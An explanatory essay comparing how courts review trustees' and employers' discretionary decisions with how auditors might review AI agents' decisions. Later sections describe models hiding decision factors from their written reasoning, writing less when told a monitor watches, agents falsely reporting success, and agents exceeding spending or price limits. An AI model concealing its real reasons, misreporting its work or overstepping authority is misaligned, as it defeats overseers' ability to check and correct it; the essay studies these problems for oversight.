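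In the High Court's *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), Mr Justice Briggs traced the rule to *Re Beloved Wilkes's Charity* (1851). The charity's trustees had elected one candidate, and the father of another complained. Lord Truro, the Lord Chancellor, said a court could examine whether the trustees had deliberated honestly and fairly, but not usually whether they had reached the right answer. If they said only that they had met, considered the matter and come to a conclusion, the court had no means of finding that they had failed in their duty. But if they gave a reason and it did not justify their conclusion, the court could correct the decision.

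Trustees who give reasons therefore take a risk that silent trustees avoid. Suppose Ruth's trustees refuse to pay for a grandchild's course. If they write only that they have considered the request, the grandchild has very little to challenge. But if they wrongly write that the college is not accredited, the grandchild has grounds to challenge the refusal.

In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1965), a beneficiary unhappy with how the trustees had shared out the capital asked for their correspondence and the agendas and minutes of their meetings. The trustees gave her the accounts and copies of earlier distributions, and the Court of Appeal let them withhold the rest. Her lawyers had argued that trust papers belong to the beneficiaries. The judges thought that even if this was true, the trustees' right to keep their reasons private came first.

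In *Schmidt v Rosewood* (2003), the Privy Council stopped basing a beneficiary's access to trust documents on ownership. It held that a beneficiary who asks for documents is asking the court to use its power to supervise trusts. Someone who may never receive anything from the trust can therefore ask, but nobody is automatically entitled to see the documents. The court decides who may see which documents, whether to black out parts, and whether only a professional adviser may inspect them.

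In *Breakspear*, three beneficiaries wanted to read the letter of wishes that Basil Dunning had written to the trustees, so that they could plan their lives. Briggs held that such a letter is normally confidential because it exists to help with a confidential process. Trustees may release it if they think that would be best for the trust, and need not give reasons for that choice either. The trust deed is different because it defines the trustees' powers.

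Trustees cannot always keep their reasons private. If they ask a judge to approve their refusal, they will in practice have to explain it. If a beneficiary sues over a particular decision, the ordinary rules of litigation apply, and a document's relevance and necessity matter much more than its confidentiality. But courts resist claims brought mainly to obtain the documents.

Judges elsewhere have taken different approaches to disclosure. Mondaq's *The final word on disclosure of trust information to beneficiaries* reports that New Zealand's Supreme Court, in *Erceg v Erceg*, said a judge must decide about disclosure independently and not merely review the trustee's choice. In *BX v T* (2025), the Guernsey Court of Appeal refused disclosure to BX, whom the trustees could have added as a beneficiary but had not, because BX had not shown a strong expectation of being added.

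### Is the secrecy justified?

In *Londonderry*, Lord Justice Salmon thought that nothing would be more likely to embitter a family than making trustees state their reasons, and that few people would agree to be trustees if they had to do so. Briggs added that secrecy lets trustees inquire discreetly into things they may need to know, such as whether a beneficiary has a fatal illness without knowing it. A Jersey court worried that trustees would not speak freely about someone's character weaknesses if that person could later read the minutes.

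The best-known critic is Michael Kirby, an Australian judge who dissented in a similar case in 1992. He considered the old rule paternalistic and thought beneficiaries were entitled to reasonable assurance that their trustees were acting with integrity. The English textbook *Underhill and Hayton* makes the more practical objection that beneficiaries need to see what the settlor wanted in order to show that the trustees ignored it.

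Briggs replied that beneficiaries may investigate whether trustees were honest and fair, but not whether they were rational or correct. That is hard to reconcile with *Pitt v Holt*, decided five years later, which lets a beneficiary challenge a decision on the ground that the trustees failed to consider what mattered. A beneficiary will struggle to prove that without knowing what the trustees did consider. Briggs accepted that bad trustees could hide behind the rule, but thought the court's power to order disclosure made the risk manageable.

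Briggs argued that settlors should not be able to bind their trustees to silence, because secrecy can damage a decision. In one of his examples, a settlor's letter accuses a beneficiary of something that only the beneficiary could confirm or deny. If the trustees keep the letter secret, they may never find out that the accusation is false.

### What silence can cost an employer

Parties to a contract have less protection. In *Hills v Niksun Inc* (2016), the Court of Appeal heard the case of Mr Hills, a salesman who spent nine months in Niksun's British office. Niksun sold security software to Credit Suisse and gave the British office 48% of the commission on the Asian and Pacific part of the deal, but Mr Hills thought his office deserved more.

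The commission plan gave 34% of an order to the "Point of Influence", meaning the place that really controlled the account. Mr Salgame, a manager in America, had decided that this was the United States. But he had also told the British manager that the UK would be "looked after", which the British manager took to mean two-thirds of the commission. Niksun did not call Mr Salgame to give evidence. Its lawyers instead pointed to facts that could have supported his decision.

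Lord Justice Vos said that a judge could not find the decision rational without at least knowing what Mr Salgame had taken into account. Otherwise, the court could not rule out that Mr Salgame had picked the figure by "throwing darts at a dart board" or tossing coins, though Vos did not find that this had happened.

Mr Hills still had the burden of proving his claim, and Niksun had to produce evidence that its decision was reasonable only once he had shown grounds for doubting it. The conversation about being "looked after" was enough to do that. The trial judge could then decide the matter himself, and his award of two-thirds stood, giving Mr Hills an extra £6,701.75. Besides Niksun's silence, the plan's detailed rules counted against it by limiting its discretion, and nobody at the trial had suggested a figure between 48% and two-thirds.

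So an employer and a trustee can both stay silent until someone has a reason to doubt them. For an employer, that reason can be a doubt about its rationality, but on Briggs's view a trustee can keep its reasoning confidential unless there are grounds to question its honesty or fairness. That difference is easier to defend for a family trust, where confidentiality may protect a dying relative, than for a company dividing up commission.

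### What if nobody can say how a machine decided?

Tom Whittaker, a solicitor at Burges Salmon, applied *Hills* to machine learning in SCL's *Can Machine Learning and black box systems properly exercise contractual discretion?* (2023). A machine-learning system works out its own methods from examples, and its owner may see only what goes in and what comes out. A company that lets such a system exercise a contractual discretion may be unable to explain the result, and a court could conclude that it had, in effect, decided by throwing darts.

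The company might have had a good reason to choose an opaque system. Whittaker observes that a cancer patient may care more about an accurate diagnosis than an explanation of it, and that more accurate systems are often harder to explain. A court could ask whether the company balanced accuracy and explainability reasonably. But a good reason for choosing the system would not explain its decision about a particular person.

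A court could instead ask what the programmer intended. Singapore's courts did this in *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by computer programs. The judge had to decide what one side knew about the other's mistake, and looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the relevant part of the software. That works for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input.

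Whittaker gives several reasons why it may not work for machine learning. The same input can produce different outputs. The system may have learned things that nobody programmed, and may keep learning after its release. Dozens of people at several companies may each understand only one part of it, and their documents may be out of date. The difficulty is greater with a language model, because the engineers who trained it had no intention about how Niksun should split its commission. The nearest thing to a programmer's intention is whatever Niksun wrote in its instructions.

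If a court cannot examine the process, it may have to rely on the outcome. Whittaker mentions tools that make systems easier to explain, such as a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. But since 2023, many companies have begun using AI agents that write out their reasoning in ordinary English as they work. This written reasoning looks like a better answer to *Hills* than anything Niksun offered.

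### Are an agent's written reasons its real ones?

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it resembles the minutes of a trustees' meeting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

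But a model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 models questions with hints and examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, so an auditor cannot assume that one model discloses such influences as often as another. A second method of scoring the same reasoning gave an average of 82.6%, so the result also depends on how the reasoning is judged.

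*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that are closer to legal discretions. Seven models chose whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. For each task, another AI model read a few of the files and suggested facts that might sway the decision. For each suggested fact, the researchers made two versions of each file, one that emphasised the fact and one that played it down or removed it, and compared the decisions.

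If *D*⁺ is the number of files that the model approves only with the fact, *D*⁻ the number it approves only without it, and *n* the number of files, the size of the effect is

$$\Delta=\frac{D^{+}-D^{-}}{n}$$

If 222 of 2,500 loan applications succeed only with the fact and 130 succeed only without it, the effect is 92 ÷ 2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points. Chance alone would usually produce a gap between the two counts of no more than about 2√(222 + 130), or 38, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 92. The researchers set a stricter threshold because they were testing many facts at once. They reported an effect as hidden only if the model's stated reasons included the fact in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

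In one of the hidden effects, also 3.7 points, Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans when a sentence in the application connected the applicant with a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would satisfy a reviewer who read it alone. Lord Truro's rule lets a court correct a decision when the stated reason does not support it, but here each stated reason supported its decision.

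Most of the hidden effects in hiring were between three and five points, and some favoured women or people whose names suggested they were Black. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent shift, fair or not, so a preference for fluent Spanish speakers counts even if the job requires Spanish. The models are now old, and they often mentioned the facts that influenced them, but an auditor cannot tell from the reasoning alone in which decisions they left one out.

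### Newer models can do more without writing it down

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

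One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about six. Maths problems differ from decisions such as those on grant applications, but many of the decisions that companies hand to agents would take a person well under 40 minutes. A model might therefore settle one without writing down anything that mattered to the decision.

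AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI had found that the models of the time had difficulty controlling their written reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. AISI gave the models explicit instructions in its tests, and has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

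At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, and compared how different stages of development affect these abilities. The first improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to its internal design. The second could increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text written by other models. Neither ability perfectly measures how well people can oversee a model, but together they led the researchers to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can't easily fix this by being more careful, because they are always trying to improve prediction.

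Some evidence points the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it improved all three. This would help an auditor who wants to know what an agent is about to do. It might help less with the loan decisions, because a paragraph about debts can predict a refusal well without mentioning religion.

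The Jersey court's worry about inhibited trustees also has a counterpart in AI agents. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If an operator announces that it will judge an agent by the reasons it gives, the agent may give fewer reasons.

An auditor should therefore keep the written reasoning but treat it as one piece of evidence. If an agent writes that it is refusing a student because she complained last year, the auditor has good reason to investigate. When the stated reason is sensible, the auditor still does not know whether it affected the decision.

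### What to record besides the reasons

Suppose Niksun had let an AI agent divide the commission. The agent gives the British office 48% and writes that the American team controlled the account. An auditor would need four other records to check this.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The documents and messages the agent received | Whether they included the promise that the UK would be "looked after" |
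| The instructions in force that day, from the developer, Niksun and the user | Which version of the commission plan applied, and whether anyone had told the agent to favour one office |
| Each tool the agent used, with its request and the result | Whether the agent searched the sales records or merely assumed that the Americans had led the deal |
| The exact version of the model and its settings | Which model the auditor must use to repeat the decision with the promise added or removed |

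An auditor can use these records to do a re-run test, which does not depend on the agent's honesty about its reasons. Without a list of what the agent received, nobody could tell whether it had overlooked the promise or never received it, and the two problems need quite different remedies.

Niksun would have to save all this when the agent made the decision. Mr Salgame could have come to court and tried to remember what he was thinking, but an agent asked to explain its decision a year later has only the log, and its new explanation may be no more than a plausible guess. Some of the records may also belong to the developer or another supplier. Whittaker advises companies to find out who can explain a system's decisions and whether outsiders have a duty to cooperate. Such a duty is much easier to arrange before a dispute.

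Long tasks produce more text than anyone can read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) worked with a test in which AI agents generated almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Their software uses a language model to label what the agents were doing at each stage, and a reviewer can trace every label back to the part of the log it came from. Auditors need that link because without it they would only be replacing an agent's account of its conduct with another model's.

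The logs will also contain other people's private information. An agent that awards hardship grants may compare one student's bank statements with another's medical letters, and a student who is refused should not get to read the other's records. The methods in *Schmidt* suit this problem well. An independent auditor could inspect the whole file under a promise of confidentiality, while the student receives the parts about her own application, with other people's details blacked out.

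*Hills* suggests a sensible way to handle missing records. An auditor with no other reason for concern should probably just report a gap in the log, since the gap does not prove that the agent decided badly. But if the student can show that she sent a letter about losing her job, and the university cannot show that its agent opened it, the auditor should not assume that the agent did.

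## What happens to a flawed decision, and who reviews the reviewer?

Once the university learns that its agent never opened Maya's letter, it could pay her the grant, have the agent decide again, or let the refusal stand. Courts face a similar choice when they find a flaw in a decision by a trustee or a company, and what they do depends mostly on the kind of flaw.

### Void and voidable decisions

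If Ruth's trustees pay £40,000 to a neighbour, the payment is void, meaning it never had legal effect. Nobody has to show that better trustees would have acted differently. If they instead pay the money to the eldest grandchild without finding out that the youngest is ill, the payment is at most voidable, so it stands unless a court sets it aside.

| What the trustees did | Legal status of the decision |
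|---|---|
| Went beyond the wording of the power | Void |
| Signed without realising they had a decision to make | Void |
| Used the power for an improper purpose | Void on current authority, though judges have doubted it |
| Overlooked something important, seriously enough to break their duty | Voidable |
| Deliberated imperfectly, without breaking their duty | Valid |

The doubt about improper purpose comes from *Cloutte v Storey* (1911). A man received a share of a trust through an improper use of a power, borrowed money against it, and twice falsely declared that the gift was genuine. The Court of Appeal held that the gift was void, so the lender had no security, even though it knew nothing of the impropriety. A court could have protected the lender if the gift had been voidable. In *Pitt v Holt*, Lord Walker found the reasoning hard to follow and said the decision might have to be revisited.

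A voidable decision is harder to undo. A beneficiary harmed by it must normally bring the claim, and may lose because of a defence such as long delay or having agreed to the payment. The judge can then choose whether to intervene, and may let the decision stand if the breach made no difference, as happened in Ashley Dawson-Damer's case.

The judge can also attach conditions to cancelling a payment. Suppose the eldest grandchild has already spent £15,000 of the £40,000 on flying lessons. A judge might cancel the payment only if the trustees agree not to reclaim the £15,000 from him. According to Lord Walker, a court may also want to know what the trustees would do with the money next, and require them to promise to do it.

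A court may have options besides setting the decision aside. Lord Walker recalled an earlier judge's list of what a court can do when trustees fail to use a power they have a duty to use. It can appoint new trustees, have representatives of the beneficiaries draw up a plan, or order a particular distribution if the proper basis for one is clear. Many trust deeds excuse trustees from paying compensation for honest mistakes, but such a clause doesn't stop a court from removing the trustees or ordering people who received trust money to return it.

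Usually, though, the decision goes back to the same trustees, as it did in Mr Kerr's case. A fault in how they decided seldom shows what they should have decided. Once Ruth's trustees know about the youngest grandchild's illness, they might pay for none of the pilot training, half of it, or all of it and help the youngest from the rest of the fund. A judge who chose among these options would be using a discretion that Ruth gave to her brother and her accountant.

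### When a contractual decision fails

It is less clear what should happen when a company misuses a contractual discretion. Varuhas (2022) shows in *Three Issues in the Law of Contractual Discretion* that judges have treated such decisions as breaches that lead to damages, as void, and as voidable. Many writers assume the first, that the company must pay damages as it would for any other broken promise.

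Damages are a poor remedy for a flawed discretionary decision. Suppose an employer refuses a banker a bonus because her manager dislikes her accent, when a rational employer might have paid anything from £10,000 to £40,000. Contract damages are meant to give people what they were promised, but the employer promised her only a rational decision. A judge who awards her £25,000 is making the choice that the contract left to the employer. In a 2004 case about a broker's bonus, the Court of Appeal accepted that judges assessing damages have to put themselves in the employer's position. Other claimants have received nothing because they could not prove that one figure was more likely than another. Damages also leave the original decision in force, which matters if it will keep affecting someone for years.

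Treating the decision as void works well when the contract sets a default outcome. BP's opinion about Mr Braganza's death was invalid, so it owed his widow the fixed benefit. In *Mallone*, an employer reduced a former employee's share options to zero. The reduction was invalid and the time for making a valid one had passed, so he was entitled to the value of the options. The owners of a ship called the *Product Star* refused to dock at an agreed port, relying on a clause that allowed this if the port was too dangerous. Their decision had no rational basis, so they had no excuse for breaking their promise to unload there.

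The banker's contract has no such default. If the refusal of her bonus never legally existed, it is also hard to see how it could be a breach entitling her to damages. Varuhas therefore sees advantages in treating these decisions as voidable, so that a judge can either cancel the decision or leave it in place and award money. He suggests that judges could start by presuming the decision is void, then apply a published list of exceptions, which would make the results easier to predict.

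On this approach, a judge would normally send a decision back to the employer if it involves a broad judgement, such as the size of a bonus. Awarding money would be better if the employer only had to grant or refuse a fixed benefit, had given it to everyone else in the same position, and had refused this person for an irrelevant reason. A judge might also avoid sending the decision back if the contract has ended or there is reason to doubt the employer's good faith. In *Hills v Niksun*, the trial judge set the commission himself.

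### The judge's discretion has limits too

A judge choosing among these remedies also exercises discretion, and could be as careless or prejudiced as a trustee. Lord Walker said that the court's discretion is "not at large" and must follow settled principles. A second court can check whether the judge followed them.

The classic account of that check comes from the case of Everard House, a builders' hardware agent in Sydney. In July 1934 he took six bath-heaters on credit for a little over £31, pawned them within days for about £34, and never paid the supplier. After he went bankrupt, he admitted an offence involving two of the heaters, and the judge sentenced him to three months' imprisonment with hard labour. The maximum was six months.

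House appealed on the ground that the sentence was excessive. The High Court of Australia (1936), the country's highest court, said it was not enough that the appeal judges would have chosen a different sentence. They had to find an error of one of these kinds:

- The judge acted on a wrong principle.
- Something irrelevant influenced the judge.
- The judge mistook the facts.
- The judge failed to consider something important.
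- The result was "unreasonable or plainly unjust", so there must have been an error even if nobody could identify it.

Australian courts still use this list, and for many decisions besides sentencing. It closely resembles the questions English courts ask about trustees and employers. The one large difference is that an appeal court that finds an error may make the decision itself if it has the necessary information. It can do this because it is reviewing another judge, whom nobody chose personally in the way Ruth chose her brother.

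House lost his appeal because the High Court could not call his sentence unreasonable, though it was severe, or find any other error in it. The court did correct the first judge's written order, which directed the prosecution to go ahead with several other charges even though the judge had said the Crown could decide whether to pursue them. The High Court added words that left the choice to the Attorney-General. An auditor of AI agents should likewise compare what an agent decided with what it recorded, since an agent can reach a sensible decision and then enter the wrong thing in a form.

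### Discretion without blanket rules

American appeal courts ask whether a judge has "abused" a discretion. A judge can do this without misconduct, by honestly applying the wrong principle. In the US Supreme Court case *eBay Inc. et al. v. MercExchange, L. L. C* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent owned by MercExchange, which had licensed its patents to other companies. MercExchange asked for an injunction, a court order that would make eBay stop.

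An injunction is an equitable remedy, so winning the case did not entitle MercExchange to one. It had to show that:

1. it had suffered an injury that could not be repaired;
2. money would not be adequate compensation;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides justified an injunction; and
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The trial judge recited this test and refused an injunction, but suggested that a patent owner who was willing to sell licences and made no commercial use of the patent could not suffer irreparable harm. The appeal court reversed, applying a general rule that infringers face an injunction unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Supreme Court unanimously held that both courts were wrong because each had replaced the test with a rule for a whole class of cases. A university researcher, for example, might sensibly prefer to license an invention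 and still deserve an injunction. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the patent owner should get one.

The justices disagreed about how much past practice should count. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "discretion is not whim" and that like cases should be decided alike. He pointed out that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since the early 19th century. Justice Kennedy replied that this history helps only when the new case resembles the old ones. He wrote that some firms now used patents mainly to extract fees, and that the threat of an injunction gave them too much bargaining power. Three other justices joined Kennedy and two joined Roberts. Judges who apply the four factors therefore consider the same questions, but have a good deal of room to answer them differently.

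### What to do about an AI agent's decision

The legal outcomes correspond roughly to four things an auditor could recommend.

| What the auditor finds | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no authority | Cancel the act, even if it did no harm | It paid £450 for the Lisbon trip when the limit was £400 |
| The agent acted within its authority but overlooked something | Reverse the act if that harmed someone | It booked a flight that lands after a meeting in the user's calendar |
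| The agent overlooked something and the choice is still open | Supply the missing facts and have the decision made again | It refused Maya a grant without opening her letter |
| The same fault affects many decisions | Correct the instruction or the model, then reopen the affected decisions | It paid passengers who wrote in Portuguese less than others |

The user may keep the £450 booking, since a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards. If the meeting in Lisbon has moved to the next day, the user has no reason to change the flight, but the developer should still hear that the agent ignored the calendar.

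Sending a decision back is quick and cheap with an AI agent, and this creates a problem that courts don't have with trustees. In the earlier example, the agent gave Maya a grant in 65% of runs once it had her letter. A single new run would still refuse her about one time in three. A sympathetic member of staff who reran the case until the agent agreed would get a grant within three attempts about 96% of the time:

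$$1-0.35^3\approx 0.96$$

The member of staff would then be making the decision. The university should choose a method, such as taking the majority of five runs, before anyone sees a result. If the auditor thinks the agent is reading the letter but ignoring it, a grant officer should decide instead, which is the nearest equivalent to appointing a new trustee.

Repeated faults take more work to fix. Suppose 2,000 students applied, 400 of them had a newer document in their folders, and the agent opened it in only 30% of those cases. It would have missed about 280. A new instruction to read the latest document would help next year's applicants but not those 280, most of whom probably don't know anything went wrong. The university should decide all 280 cases again. Some of the missed documents will make no difference, so giving every one of these applicants a grant would be the kind of blanket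 rule the Supreme Court rejected in *eBay*. The university should also test the new instruction on applications the agent handled well, in case the agent now gives too much weight to whatever arrived last.

### Acts that nobody can take back

Some acts can't be undone. An agent may have emailed Maya's medical letter to the wrong person, deleted the only copy of a file or sold shares that have since doubled in price. Calling the email void doesn't change the fact that the recipient has read the letter. The auditor can recommend compensation and a warning to the people affected, but stopping the agent beforehand would have been much better.

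Developers partly rely on the agent to stop itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model goes ahead on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. This is the company's description of its own product, and the agent still has to recognise which decisions are consequential. An operator could add a simpler protection, such as holding every payment above £100 for an hour so that a mistaken one is easy to cancel in that time.

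Other people may also have relied on the act. Say an agent sells its user's bicycle for £200, below the user's minimum of £250, and the buyer has paid and taken it home. If the user led the buyer to believe that the agent could agree a price, agency law will generally hold the user to the sale. The auditor can still record that the agent exceeded its authority, and the user may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Because the buyer could not see the private limit, holding the user to the sale seems fairer than the result in *Cloutte v Storey*, where an innocent lender bore the loss.

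A fixed budget creates a similar difficulty. If the money Maya should have received went to another student, who has spent it on rent, the university should pay Maya from other funds, because the other student did nothing wrong and may be just as poor.

### Can an AI system be the reviewer?

Nobody can read every decision of an agent that makes thousands a day, so companies will want another AI system to review them. Some faults are easy to catch with a simple program, such as one that compares a payment with a limit. The program in Liu's negotiation tests blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements. Deciding whether a grant officer could reasonably have refused Maya requires judgement, and the evidence on how well AI systems judge such questions is much less encouraging.

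*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where there is no answer key and the best available measure is agreement with experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to predict which one a researcher strongly preferred.

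Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, judged 60% of 92 pairs of proposals correctly. Tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other 18 models from chance. They estimate that human experts would score 77%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. It was the only one of five models that benefited from extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

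These scores are weaker evidence about auditing than they might seem, because the models had to predict which of two proposals an expert preferred, and both could have been perfectly respectable. A reviewer of a discretionary decision should instead ask whether the decision falls outside the range of reasonable ones, which may well be easier. People found the prediction task hard too. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, counting all their judgements and not just the confident ones. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and information for a considered view.

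The reasons for the models' mistakes are more worrying for an auditor. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. In the terms of *House v The King*, something irrelevant had influenced the reviewer. An AI reviewer with the same habit might approve an agent's decision because it closely followed the wording of the user's request, and miss that the decision defeated the request's purpose.

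A company can test for these faults before it relies on an AI reviewer. It can show the reviewer the same two decisions in both orders and pass the case to a person if the verdict changes. It can also mix in decisions with known faults, such as a refusal that ignored a letter, and count how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer should preferably be a different model from the agent, since a model may judge its own mistakes to be sound.

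Someone also has to hear complaints about the AI reviewer. If Maya appeals after it approves the decision to refuse her, a grant officer could use the High Court of Australia's list. The officer would look for a wrong principle, an irrelevant influence, a mistake of fact or a missing consideration, and would not overturn the verdict merely because they disagreed with it. The last item on the list, a plainly unjust result, is especially useful with AI because it lets the officer reopen a case even if nobody can find out how the agent or its reviewer reached that result.

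## Why do courts defer, and do those reasons apply to AI agents?

A grant officer who hears Maya's appeal may have to uphold a refusal they would not have made. Lawyers call this deference. Judges usually justify it on the grounds that the person with the discretion was chosen to hold it and tends to know more than the judge. An auditor who gives an AI agent the same latitude needs to check whether those reasons apply to the agent.

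### A second chance for Xerox

Many of the arguments for deference appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Conkright et al. v. Frommert et al* (2010). About a hundred employees left Xerox in the 1980s, took their pensions as lump sums, and later came back. The pension plan's administrator had to avoid paying them twice for the same years, so it initially deducted what each lump sum would have grown to in the plan's investment funds. An appeals court called this unreasonable because the plan did not mention this method and nobody had properly warned the employees.

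The administrator then proposed deducting the lump sum plus interest, at a rate fixed on the day of the original payment. The trial judge gave this proposal no deference and deducted only the original sum. For a $20,000 payment made twenty years before retirement, at 6% interest, the administrator would deduct about $64,000 and the judge $20,000.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that one honest mistake does not end deference, so the judge should have asked only whether the administrator's new method was reasonable. The employer had given the administrator authority to interpret the plan in general, not only on the first attempt. Deference also lets an employer rely on the administrator's expertise, settles disputes without costly litigation, and keeps courts in California and New York from reading the same plan differently. The judge's own method showed a risk of closer review.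 It ignored interest, which actuaries told the court they had never seen a comparable plan do, and it left returning workers better off than colleagues who had never left.

McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court Bolsters Deferential Review of ERISA Plan Administrators’ Decisions* reports that Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought trust law allows judges to defer but does not require it. He also thought a rule of "one free honest mistake" would lead to new litigation about what counts as honest.

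### Did anyone choose the agent for its judgement?

Ruth picked her brother and her accountant because she knew them. A judge who remakes their decision also overrides her choice of who should decide, and appeal courts can be strict about this. Swinhoe-Standen (2024), in *Is the non-intervention principle a flexible concept*, describes an Isle of Man case in which a settlor's widow wanted a third of the fund. The trustees read the settlor's letter of wishes as favouring later generations. The first judge accepted the widow's reading, decided that paying her the third was the only reasonable course, and ordered the trustees to do it. The appeal court reversed the order because the trustees had not surrendered their discretion, were not deadlocked, and had more than one reasonable course open to them.

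People choose AI agents too, but they usually know very little about how the agents make decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only nine explicitly let users choose between models from different providers. Developers may have published more since then, but a user who picks an agent from this market is hardly in Ruth's position.

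An operator can learn something about an agent's judgement before choosing it. The university, for example, could run its agent on last year's applications for three months and study the results before letting it award grants. The students would have no say in the choice, just as Ruth's grandchildren had no say in who their trustees were, but it would still deserve some weight, at least until the developer changed the model.

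### Does the agent know more than its reviewer?

The university's agent may have read every page of 2,000 applications, which no auditor will do. But its expertise is harder to predict than a person's. Current models can solve hard competition maths problems, yet they often misjudge which research proposals experts prefer. Most people can guess that an accountant will be better at tax than at medicine, but an agent writes about both with the same fluency, so its fluency doesn't show which it is better at.

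A good score on a test is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 runs that a benchmark of professional tasks had recorded as passes. They checked whether the benchmark's grader would pass the saved work again, whether the answer came from work the agent had done, whether the agent's report of success was true, and whether the agent scored similarly when it repeated the task. Only 19 of the 84 runs passed all four checks. Not all of the other 65 were wrong, because a run also failed if the researchers could not re-run its grader. But every agent they tested had some passes with no traceable calculation behind them.

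An auditor should therefore defer to an agent only on the kinds of decision someone has tested it on. For example, a good record on tax forms isn't a reason to defer to it on hardship grants.

### What does a second opinion cost?

When trustees have to decide again, they meet again and probably pay lawyers out of the beneficiaries' money. An agent can repeat a decision in minutes for very little money, so cost is a much weaker reason to defer to it. The main burden is the time someone must spend judging the results.

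Repeating a task can also show that an agent had no settled judgement for an auditor to defer to. Sediqin and colleagues had each agent attempt each task five times under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks did not get the same result (pass, partial or fail) every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. If an agent refuses to pay Maya on Monday but would have paid her on Tuesday on the same facts, the refusal was due to chance.

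Asking different models is also cheap, but it may add less than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If *k* forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

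$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human range comes from other research and because two forecasters who both say 50% will make the same error whatever happens, even if they reached that figure independently. The models are also old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

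### Decisions have to end somewhere

The eldest grandchild can't start training as a pilot if his cousins can reopen the payment every year. This argument applies to AI agents almost unchanged, because its purpose is to protect people who have relied on a decision, whether a trustee or a program made it.

People's reliance on a decision is a much stronger reason to leave awards alone than refusals. A student who received a grant may have signed a lease, but few people arrange their lives around having been refused one. The university can reopen its decision to refuse Maya a grant without upsetting anybody's plans, provided it has money left. An auditor of its agent could therefore reasonably reopen refusals more readily than awards, though there would still have to be a deadline for doing so.

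### An agent has nothing to lose

Judges can defer to trustees partly because trustees already have reasons to be careful. A trustee who breaks a duty may have to repay the loss personally, and may also feel ashamed. Clauses in the trust deed can reduce the financial risk, but *How “Absolute” is Absolute Discretion*, a commentary by the New York law firm Farrell Fritz, warns that these clauses protect trustees less than their wording suggests.

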